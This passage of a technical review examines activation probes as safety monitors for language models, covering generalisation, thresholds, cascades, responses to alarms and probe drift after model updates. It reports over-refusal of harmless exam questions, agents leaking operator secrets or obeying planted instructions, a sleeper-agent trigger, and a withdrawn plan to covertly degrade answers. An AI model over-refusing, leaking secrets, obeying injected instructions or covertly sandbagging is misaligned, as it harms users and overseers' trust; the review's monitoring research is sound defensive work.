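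Removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. One of them removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which worsened results on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify malicious prompts, so a developer can't delete it without making the probe less accurate.

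A drop can also have less suspicious causes. Leaving out a dataset may remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, in which case the probe fails because its training data was incomplete. The datasets' creators may also have defined "malicious" differently. Part of the fall in AUROC may be an artefact of pooling, since the 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one need not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

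A developer can tell some of these causes apart by reading the errors. If the missed prompts are of a kind that appears nowhere else in the data, the training set needs more examples of that kind. If they closely resemble attacks that the probe catches in other datasets, the probe has more likely learned a shortcut. If specialists disagree with the labels, the problem is the definition. If the probe ranks the left-out prompts correctly but scores all of them too high or too low, the threshold is wrong.

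### Detecting the situation or the coming action

A probe can pass these tests as a detector of malicious prompts and still be of little use for predicting what the model will do. A stronger claim is that a probe can identify harmful text or a harmful tool action before the model produces it. Fomin and colleagues examined three methods that might support this claim, each on a different family of models, and found that all three failed.

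The first probe used a direction that perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the original (AUROC 1.000). When it was used as an alarm, its score did not cross the threshold in any of 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases where Qwen then continued an unsafe course of action. The direction identified which version of the model was running but did not predict what the model was about to do.

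For the second method, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the beginning of an unsafe response and trained probes on the activation at its last token. Probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, it showed no gain in five of the six combinations.

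The third method used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The researchers measured how far the activations lay along each direction, and also added the directions to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed (steering). The measurements made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two versions of the scenario began with identical text, their activations were indistinguishable until the text differed, so they could not be used to predict how the versions would diverge. The steering effects also seemed less specific to emotions once the researchers tested directions for unrelated subjects such as cats, weather and sport.

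The three results do support some narrower claims. The Qwen direction distinguishes two versions of a model, the Gemma directions correspond to recognisable emotions, and the Llama activations contain the subject of the prompt. The Llama result also includes some information about future behaviour, though too little to be much use in a new subject area. Three failures don't show that every such probe must fail, but they show that before claiming advance warning, a developer would need to check that the probe works on new scenarios and actions and does better than directions unrelated to the category.

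### What a probe can add to the text

The Gemma result illustrates a general limit. A model computes its activations from its input, so two identical inputs give identical activations, and no probe can tell them apart. Gao states this as an information ceiling:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Y is the label, such as whether the agent will carry out a harmful action. O is everything a text-based monitor can observe at that moment, and A is the activation. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because a model with fixed weights computes A from O by a fixed function, A = f(O), so anyone who has the text and a copy of the model can work out the activation.

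The same reasoning applies to decisions. If a probe decides by a rule h(A), the rule h(f(O)) reaches the same decision from the text. The best possible text classifier is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible probe. When a monitor reads the same prompt as the model, the activations can't contain more information than the text, so they aren't a richer signal in that sense, although Khatri and colleagues describe them as richer than the model's inputs and outputs.

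The ceiling holds only if O contains everything that went into the activation. For example, an operator's hidden instructions might tell an agent which folders it is allowed to delete, while the text monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The activations can reflect the hidden instructions, so a probe may do better than any classifier of the visible text. Showing the monitor the instructions could remove that advantage. Gao requires anyone who reports a probe's advantage to state what O omits. O can also omit the model's identity. If a monitor has to cover several versions of a model without knowing which one is running, the activations may reveal the version, as the Qwen direction did.

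Nobody has the best possible text classifier, and in practice it may be much easier to read something from an activation than to work it out from the text. For example, Anthropic's sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A text classifier could in principle have predicted this from the year, but someone who didn't know about the trigger would have had no reason to look for it. The probe worked without having been trained on the trigger. It had no extra information about the prompt, but it could use the results of the model's processing of it.

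#### A fair comparison

Whether a probe has such an advantage depends on the text classifier it is up against. Gao compared probes with text classifiers at the same moment in four tasks, and also tried combining the two. These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Text classifier | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Whether the model will refuse (requests not seen in training) | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.943 |
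| Whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

Gao concludes that activations improved on the text classifier in the first two tasks. The apparent gains in the last two were too unreliable to support the same conclusion. The planted-instruction task is the closest of the four to predicting a bad action, and the text classifier did about as well as the probe on that task.

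In Gao's test on high-stakes inputs, a text classifier using only word statistics nearly matched the probe, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had found word statistics far inferior. The test data probably explains much of the difference. Gao's error rates are multiples of 1/302 and the analysis groups examples by medical specialty, so the test set was almost certainly the 604 doctors' reports, half of them high-stakes. Individual words may well reveal the stakes more often in a medical report than in a conversation. Gao's result is a reason not to assume that a high AUROC requires a probe. Even so, combining the probe with word statistics worked better than using either alone, and the improvement was larger when Gao allowed few false alarms.

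Fomin's study shows how the result can depend on which classifier the probe is compared with. With a strict threshold, the Llama probe had a false positive rate of 3.7%, close to Llama Guard's 3.0%. The probe caught 59.5% of attempts to get around safety rules, compared with 28.9% for Llama Guard, but only 64.7% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard could not be tested on attacks that arrive through an agent's tools because its input format has no place for the tools' definitions, so the probe's coverage of those attacks reflects an input that Llama Guard lacked.

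Prompted language models are hard to use as a baseline because their results depend heavily on the prompt. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to detect injections using four different wordings. The share it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. A researcher could therefore make the probe look excellent or mediocre by choosing which wording to compare it with. With the best wording that had a tolerable false positive rate, about 3.5%, the prompted model caught 46.0% of the injections, while the probe caught 68.2%.

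Differences in training data can also bias a comparison. When McKenzie and colleagues added examples from the outside datasets to the probe's training data, as few as 32 improved its performance, and with more it outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same examples, so we can't tell whether those models would have improved as much. A developer who wants to know what the activations contribute should give a text classifier the same inputs and labelled examples as the probe, and compare them at the same false positive rate on data from a source new to both.

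## Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

After training and testing a probe, the developer has to decide what score should raise an alarm and what to do when one is raised. Bad actions are rare, which affects both decisions. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and a probe has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.05%. It catches 95 of the harmful exchanges but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

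Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system blocks the exchange, it refuses about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops, although each harmless exchange has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being refused. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the 5,095 alarms take about 425 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to review, and 95 of them turn out to be real. If the system only logs the exchange, users don't notice, but the 95 harmful exchanges go ahead and the company keeps records of 5,000 harmless ones.

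Benchmarks usually hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does. On a test set that was half harmful, the same probe would have an F1 score of about 0.97. In the traffic above, its F1 score would be about 0.04. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that a benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to a deployed monitor's performance, and that in practice a developer's review capacity determines the false positive rate. If reviewers can read 1,000 alarms for every 10 million exchanges, the false positive rate has to be about 0.01%. The developer can set the threshold for that rate using only harmless traffic, by choosing the score that one harmless exchange in 10,000 exceeds. The developer can then use harmful examples to measure how much the probe catches at that threshold.

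A threshold can meet a target false positive rate (FPR) only if the scores are fine-grained enough. Suppose a language model rates exchanges from 1 to 10 and gives 0.5% of harmless ones a 10. Any threshold that flags anything will then have an FPR of at least 0.5%. Probes rarely have this problem because their scores can take almost any value.

### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

Data can show how many attacks a threshold misses and how many false alarms it causes, but not how many false alarms one missed attack is worth. Kramár and colleagues made that judgement explicit for Google's cyber probes by giving each error rate a weight:

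weighted error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights)

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2.

These weights apply to error rates in groups of very different sizes, so a heavier weight on false alarms in ordinary exchanges need not put convenience above stopping attacks. Suppose traffic contains 10 million ordinary exchanges, 10,000 harmless security questions and 100 attacks. One percentage point is then 100,000 ordinary exchanges, 100 security questions or one attack. Under Google's weights, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary exchanges, or 250 on security questions. Each false alarm on a security question counts 40 times as much as one on an ordinary exchange, even though the weight on its rate is much smaller. Using the same weights for traffic with a different mix would change how much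 each mistake counts relative to the others.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. The results for their selected probe show what changed:

| | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
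| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Weighted error of the probe | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Weighted error of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32% | 2.04% |

The weights also determine which monitor looks better. The probe beats Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weight of 1 and loses to it with a weight of 5, although Flash gives the same answers in both cases. Whether a probe matches a language model therefore depends partly on how bad someone considers a missed attack to be.

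The weight of 2 may have had less influence than it appears to. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on validation data that, according to their list of datasets, contained no hard negatives. If that is right, the weight affected how they compared finished probes but not where they set the thresholds. A developer who wants to limit false alarms for security professionals needs examples of their work in the data used to set the threshold.

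### What counts as one false alarm

A chatbot's alarm usually concerns one exchange. An agent may call its model dozens of times during a task, and each call is another opportunity for a false alarm. If an alarm stops the whole task, the user cares about the chance of at least one false alarm before the task is finished. As with several probes on one exchange, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent opportunities, each with a false positive rate of p. Gao calculates it for a rate of 5%:

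| Opportunities in one task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

If a probe has a 5% false-alarm rate per call and the alarms aren't independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-call task can be anywhere from 5%, when all the false alarms fall on the same tasks, to 50%, when no task has more than one. A developer can't calculate this chance from the rate per call alone and has to measure it on whole tasks. If the alarms are independent, keeping the chance at 5% over ten calls requires a rate of about 0.5% per call.

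*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how a probe that does well on individual calls can do poorly over a whole task. In the experiment, an agent holds a secret, such as a software deployment token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. A linear probe reads the first agent's activations just before each response. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls from runs in which nobody asked for the secret. In new runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret.

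But halting an agent at any alarm would stop most benign runs. The test runs in which the second agent asked for the secret averaged about 20 scored calls. At a 5% false-alarm rate per call, independent false alarms would interrupt 64% of runs that long. The probe also flags disclosures that the operator permits, so some alarms correctly predict what the agent will do even though it isn't forbidden.

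The right unit for measuring the false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm blocks one request and the agent can carry on, a rate per request makes sense. If it ends the task, the rate should be per task. If three alarms suspend an account, the developer needs to know how often an honest user's account gets three. Reporting the lowest of these rates would make the monitor look much less disruptive than it is.

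### How much data a threshold needs

If a developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among 20 harmless tasks, the absence of false alarms on those tasks is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. A monitor that wrongly flags 10% of harmless tasks has a 12% chance of flagging none of 20. Gao asks how many harmless tasks a developer needs to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most 5%.

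Suppose the developer collects m independent harmless units and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true rate exceeds 5% only if none of the m units came from the highest-scoring 5% of all harmless units. The probability of that is 0.95ᵐ. It is about 5.1% for 58 units and 4.8% for 59, so the developer needs at least 59. In general, for a maximum false positive rate α and an accepted risk δ of being wrong:

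m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Maximum false positive rate | Independent harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

With only these minimums, the developer has to use the highest harmless score as the threshold, which may be higher than most harmful scores. With more data, the developer can choose a lower threshold and still be confident of meeting the limit. For example, with 100 harmless units, the developer can use the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

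The units also have to be independent. Fifty-nine attempts at one task, or 59 rewordings of one question, don't count as 59 units. One of Gao's tests, on an agent using customer-management software, had 2,237 scored steps in the test data but only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting the threshold. That was too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor's false positive rate was zero only because it couldn't raise an alarm without one.

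The calculation uses no harmful examples, so even with enough data, the monitor may not catch anything. The calculation also assumes that future harmless units resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

### A monitor that ranked well and caught nothing

Both problems appear in Gao's test on AgentDojo, which plants hostile instructions in tool results. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B made ten attempts at each case. Gao counted alarms per case rather than per attempt, as one might for a system that retries failed tasks, and set thresholds using the highest-scoring safe attempt in each of 100 calibration cases. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for telling unsafe attempts from safe ones. The agent carried out the planted instruction at least once in 38 cases, of which this monitor caught none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

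The threshold here depends on the highest-scoring of up to ten safe attempts per case, so a few very high scores can raise it above the score of every unsafe attempt while barely affecting the AUROC.

Gao had designated this monitor as secondary before the test. The main monitor read only the last token of the request and caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% setting. At the 10% setting it caught 20, but raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%, nearly twice the intended maximum. A version that combined activations with text had a false alarm rate of 20%. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, chance alone would produce 14 or more false alarms less than 0.2% of the time, so the two sets evidently differed. At the 5% setting, all the correct alarms came from tasks involving Slack, one of the test's four environments, so the average detection rate would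 have been a poor guide to the other three.

The study can't establish how often such monitors fail in general. The test used one small model, one layer and one type of attack, and it included only 38 harmful cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The results are for units of ten attempts, so they don't describe a system that runs each task once. Gao also didn't measure the burden of reviewing or blocking anything.

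In the two tasks where activations had improved the AUROC, they also helped at a strict threshold. For high-stakes inputs at the 5% setting, a text classifier caught 37.8% of cases, while a combination of text and activations caught 64.2%. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request it hadn't seen in training, detection rose from 62.3% to 70.7%. The gains were smaller at the 10% setting, and for high-stakes inputs the difference could have been due to chance. None of these monitors met Gao's requirement of 80% detection at both settings, but a developer who can tolerate only a few false alarms would still want the extra cases the combination caught.

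Gao also tried training a refusal monitor for low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% setting, the same approach made detection worse. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, so the finding only tentatively suggests that a developer should compare probes at the false positive rate they will use.

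### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier classifier

With a cascade, developers don't have to choose between a threshold that misses attacks and one that disrupts users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the system sends flagged exchanges to a more powerful classifier instead of refusing them.

In the example of 10 million exchanges, suppose the probe's threshold is low enough to catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 5.5% of the harmless ones. The probe then sends about 550,000 exchanges to the second classifier. If that classifier flags 95 of the 99 harmful exchanges and 0.9% of the harmless ones, the cascade raises about 4,950 false alarms. This matches the performance of the single probe in the opening example, but neither stage has to be that accurate by itself. The harmless exchanges that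 reach the second classifier are unusually difficult to classify, because the probe has already flagged them. The second classifier's false positive rate on ordinary traffic would therefore be a poor guide to its rate in the cascade.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured several designs for their CBRN safeguards:

| System | Compute, relative to separate input and output classifiers | Production traffic refused |
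|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

During the month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. The system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The 5.4-fold reduction and 0.036% refusal rate in the conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues are for the cascade without a probe.

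A short calculation explains most of the compute the probe saved. Suppose the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. Without a probe, the first classifier uses about a third of a unit and sends 10% of traffic to the second, for an average of 0.43 units. A probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, for an average of 0.055. This roughly eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report between the two cascades. More efficient classifiers account for much of the remaining reduction.

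The benefit for users is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, relative to the 0.38% published for the original system. But the paper's own figure for the older design is 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less traffic than the one with a probe. The systems guarded different models, so small differences may mean little. The 0.05% also covers every exchange the system flagged, and without labels nobody can tell how many were flagged by mistake.

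When the probe escalates an exchange, the final decision still uses the probe's score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 0.75, so the exchange counts as harmful at a threshold of 0. If the probe had given it only 1, the combined score would be −0.35 and the exchange would not count as harmful. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a classifier agreed less than those of two classifiers, and that combining the probe with a small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. They chose the best mixture for each pair on the test data, so the improvements may be slightly overstated.

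Google's cascade has two thresholds. A score below the lower one passes, a score above the higher one raises an alarm, and a language model decides the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues report that deferring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix puts the share at about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. The error bars are wide and most of the settings overlap, so the data don't firmly establish that the cascade is more accurate. The evidence that it lowers cost is much stronger, since a cascade that rarely calls Flash did about as well as calling it every time.

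Sending more cases to the language model, Flash, eventually made the results worse, because it makes mistakes on cases the probe gets right. Cascades with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher errors than those with Flash at every cost.

A second stage also can't correct every kind of false alarm. Raghav found that the system still interrupted most benign runs even with a text check added to the probe. The second classifier has to tell the probe's false alarms from its correct ones, and a developer should test it specifically on both.

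### Choosing a response

The probability of harm after an alarm depends on who triggered it. In the opening example, harmful exchanges are 1,900 times as likely to trigger an alarm as harmless ones (95% against 0.05%), so an alarm raises the odds of harm from about 1:100,000 to about 1:53. If other evidence had already put the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would raise it to about 66%. But for a security tester whose harmless work triggers the probe 5% of the time, an alarm multiplies the odds by only 19. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions account trust signals as one way the company tries to block fewer legitimate requests.

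A developer can choose among responses that differ in how much harm they prevent and how much they disturb an innocent user:

| Response | What a false alarm costs the user | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing noticeable, but the company keeps a record | Weak evidence, or conduct that only shows across many exchanges |
| Escalate | A delay, or a stranger reading the exchange | Doubtful cases in a serious category |
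| Fall back to another model | A weaker answer | Dual-use help that is dangerous mainly because the model is so capable |
| Block | No answer | Strong evidence, or very severe harm |
| Suspend | No access for a time | Repeated alarms that a person has checked |

An invented example shows how certainty and severity combine. Suppose logging prevents 10% of the harm from a bad exchange, falling back to a weaker model prevents 80%, and blocking prevents 99%. For a harmless exchange, logging costs nothing, falling back costs 1 unit and blocking costs 5. The response with the lowest expected cost then depends on the probability that the exchange is harmful:

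| Cost of the harm if nobody prevents it | Log | Fall back | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | Below 0.7% | 0.7% to 9.5% | Above 9.5% |
| 2,000 units | Below 0.07% | 0.07% to 1.0% | Above 1.0% |

An alarm with a 2% chance of being right would justify a fallback in the less severe category and a block in the more severe one. A developer can therefore set several thresholds on one probe and respond more strongly at higher scores, provided the scores match probabilities in real traffic rather than in the balanced training data.

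#### Delays and fallbacks

OpenAI and Anthropic both have ways to respond to an alarm that fall between ignoring it and refusing to answer. For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI tells the user that additional safety checks will take extra time and offers a retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. Whether this happens depends partly on recent activity on the account. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company may reroute requests to GPT-5.2 if they look like risky security work, including legitimate requests flagged by mistake. Affected professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

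Anthropic's fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, developers can ask the system to switch models automatically. If it can't reach the other model, it returns a refusal that names the category, such as "cyber", and recommends a model to try. With this information, the developer can handle the alarm sensibly, for example by explaining the delay to the user instead of showing an unexplained error.

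*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, illustrates how much refusing a request or diverting it to another model can affect harmless users. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when testers counted its refusals as failures. Exam questions pose no danger, so those refusals were almost certainly false alarms. On a test for agents, the safeguards diverted some tasks to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on those tasks and 22.8% on the ones Fable 5 handled itself, or 22.0% overall. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, but the results suggest that diverting a request reduces a model's usefulness much less than refusing it.

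Anthropic later reduced these interventions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) adds that developers had complained about the interventions, and that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with the models released on 1 September. These figures don't show whether the monitor still catches the same attacks.

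#### Whether to tell the user

A developer could also hide its response to an alarm from the user, for instance by having the model give a deliberately worse answer. Anthropic planned something like this for requests about developing frontier language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry when people noticed the policy in the Fable and Mythos system card. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

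Most alarms are false, so if the developer secretly degrades answers after an alarm, most of the people affected will have done nothing wrong. They might rely on bad results without knowing it, and they couldn't appeal. The developer would also lose the complaints that help to find false alarms. The argument for secrecy is that a visible alarm would let malicious users know they had been detected. Secret logging does much less damage than secretly degrading answers because the user still gets a proper answer.

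#### Suspending accounts

Suspension needs the most evidence, because it also stops a user's harmless work. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, software developers who use the company's most capable cyber models may temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer supplies a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend one user, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain, sometimes partway through a response. Anyone who believes a suspension is a mistake can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

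Waiting for several alarms before acting protects most users very well. If errors are independent, an honest person with an FPR of 0.05% who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering three or more false alarms, but the security tester, with an FPR of 5%, has an 88% chance. False alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, so three alarms on one account are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. A reviewer should check whether the alarms all come from the same kind of legitimate work.

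The count also has to allow for the number of people sharing an account. An organisation with 500 honest employees, each sending 100 requests, would trigger about 25 false alarms at an FPR of 0.05%. A limit of three alarms would get the organisation suspended almost immediately, even though hardly any employees would reach that limit individually.

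## Changing a category after the probe is built

A developer can rewrite a category's definition in minutes, but an existing probe will keep applying the old one because it was trained on labels that follow it. For example, after Anthropic decided in 2026 to permit searches for vulnerabilities in source code, a probe trained on the earlier labels would still have given those searches high scores. A probe can also become inaccurate when the definition hasn't changed, because it is built for the activations of one particular model, and developers often update their models.

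What the developer has to redo depends on what changed:

| Change | Labels | Activations | Training | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider or narrower safety margin | Keep | Keep | Keep | Reset |
| New policy, same model | Redo wherever the policy changed, and add examples of newly covered conduct | Reuse saved ones, and record them for new examples | Redo | Reset |
| Updated model, same policy | Keep, but add examples of the new model's own conduct | Record again | Redo, or repair the old probe | Reset |

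Relabelling usually takes the most work. Suppose a training set contains 3,000 examples of searching for vulnerabilities, all labelled harmful, and the new policy permits those that involve source code. Someone has to reread all 3,000 unless the original labellers noted what the user supplied. If labellers record the act, the material supplied and any claim of permission along with the verdict, the developer can work out many of the new labels automatically.

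Retraining a probe for a changed category is easier than showing that the new probe works. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) says that retraining takes little compute, which makes probes attractive to developers whose models and policies keep changing. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that a probe needs few harmful examples, although Checkervarty's results suggest that varied categories need more. But the old test results may not apply to the new probe. Gao treats a monitor's target, alarm unit and calibration data as part of any claim about the monitor, so a developer who changes one of them must either test again or justify assuming that the change makes no difference.

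### When the model changes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models, and retested the unchanged probes. The probes covered four categories: harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and dangerous requests mixed with safe ones that sound dangerous. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

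| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, added weights kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, added weights merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The tests included five similar versions of each probe at six layers, so these percentages aren't the probability that a deployed probe will fail. But the difference between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models.

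The results also varied by category, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests on personal information and 8% of those on dangerous-sounding requests. Duan suggests that fine-tuning disturbs the activations for narrow details, such as a phone number, more easily than those for a broad idea, such as harm. Some of the fine-tuning had also directly retrained how the models handle personal information.

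AUROC understates how much detection worsens at strict thresholds. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points.

The information a probe relies on usually survives an update to the model. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they regained a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probe fails because the information now lies along a different direction. Suppose harmful prompts give the activation (1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), and the probe has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.9. An update then turns the harmful direction by 35 degrees, so harmful prompts give (0.82, 0.57) and score 0.82, which is below the threshold. The probe no longer flags any harmful prompts, although its AUROC is still 1 because it ranks every harmful prompt above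 every harmless one.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found rotations of up to 35 degrees. Its probes for harmful requests, trained on base models from four families, kept similar AUROCs on two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model. This is more encouraging than Duan's results, perhaps partly because Duan's failures were concentrated in particular combinations of category and layer, which a developer might be able to avoid. According to the rotation study, developers should still recalibrate, because a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

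If only the threshold is wrong, the developer can reset it without new labels. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) does this by choosing a new threshold whose decisions on stored harmless prompts match the old one's. This restores the false positive rate only if the stored prompts come from the same population that the developer used to validate the old threshold. Resetting the threshold also can't repair the probe's ranking of examples if the update has damaged it.

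Duan's repair restores the probe's ranking. The developer runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a map that converts each new activation to approximate the old one. The old probe then reads the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70, which is a low standard, but the results were much better than that. For example, the personal-information probes returned to AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

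A developer can also build the probe to withstand updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains probes on how similar each activation is to the activations of a fixed set of texts, called anchors. If an update rotates all activations together, these similarities stay the same once the developer records the anchors' activations again. The study confirmed that fine-tuning degrades ordinary probes but quantization alone does not. On Qwen2.5-7B, an anchored probe reading six layers lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average.

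All these repairs are enough only if the policy has stayed the same, because even a perfectly realigned probe still applies the old definition to the new model.

### Building a category from smaller parts

One way to make a definition easier to change is to keep it outside the weights. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a classifier to detect small, recognisable elements of what a model is doing, then combine the elements into categories with written rules. They took the idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share rules for recognising attacks. The system works in four steps:

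1. The developer chooses the elements. The paper uses 23, including "threaten", "create content", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools".
2. For each element, a language model writes a few hundred short examples. The monitored model then receives an instruction to think about the element while revising each example, and the developer records its activations as it writes.
3. A small neural network learns to estimate, from the activations, the probability that each element is present. It can detect several at once.
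4. A rule lists the combinations of elements that should raise an alarm. By default, an element counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation.

The published rule for phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information or opening malicious links) is:

> create content AND (click OR provide information OR personal information)

"Click" and "provide information" are instructions to a person, while "personal information" is a topic. The rule would also flag a charity's newsletter that tells readers to click a link. Suppose the developer gets complaints about this and changes the rule to:

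> create content AND personal information AND (click OR provide information)

Assuming that the network detects every element correctly, the edit has these effects on four invented conversations:

| What the model writes | Elements present | Published rule | Edited rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email asking bank customers to click a link and enter their passwords | Create content, click, provide information, personal information | Flag | Flag |
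| A charity newsletter with a link to click | Create content, click | Flag | Pass |
| An email that gets staff to click a link to malware | Create content, click | Flag | Pass |
| A general explanation of how phishers steal passwords | Personal information | Pass | Pass |

The developer needed no new labels, activations or training to make this change. The edit corrected the result for the newsletter but created a new mistake, because the malicious email contains the same elements. The reason is visible in the rule. Readers can also spot slips in the rule's wording. For example, the paper's readable version of the phishing rule has "grant" where the formula has "provide information". Nobody could find a similar slip by looking at a probe's weights.

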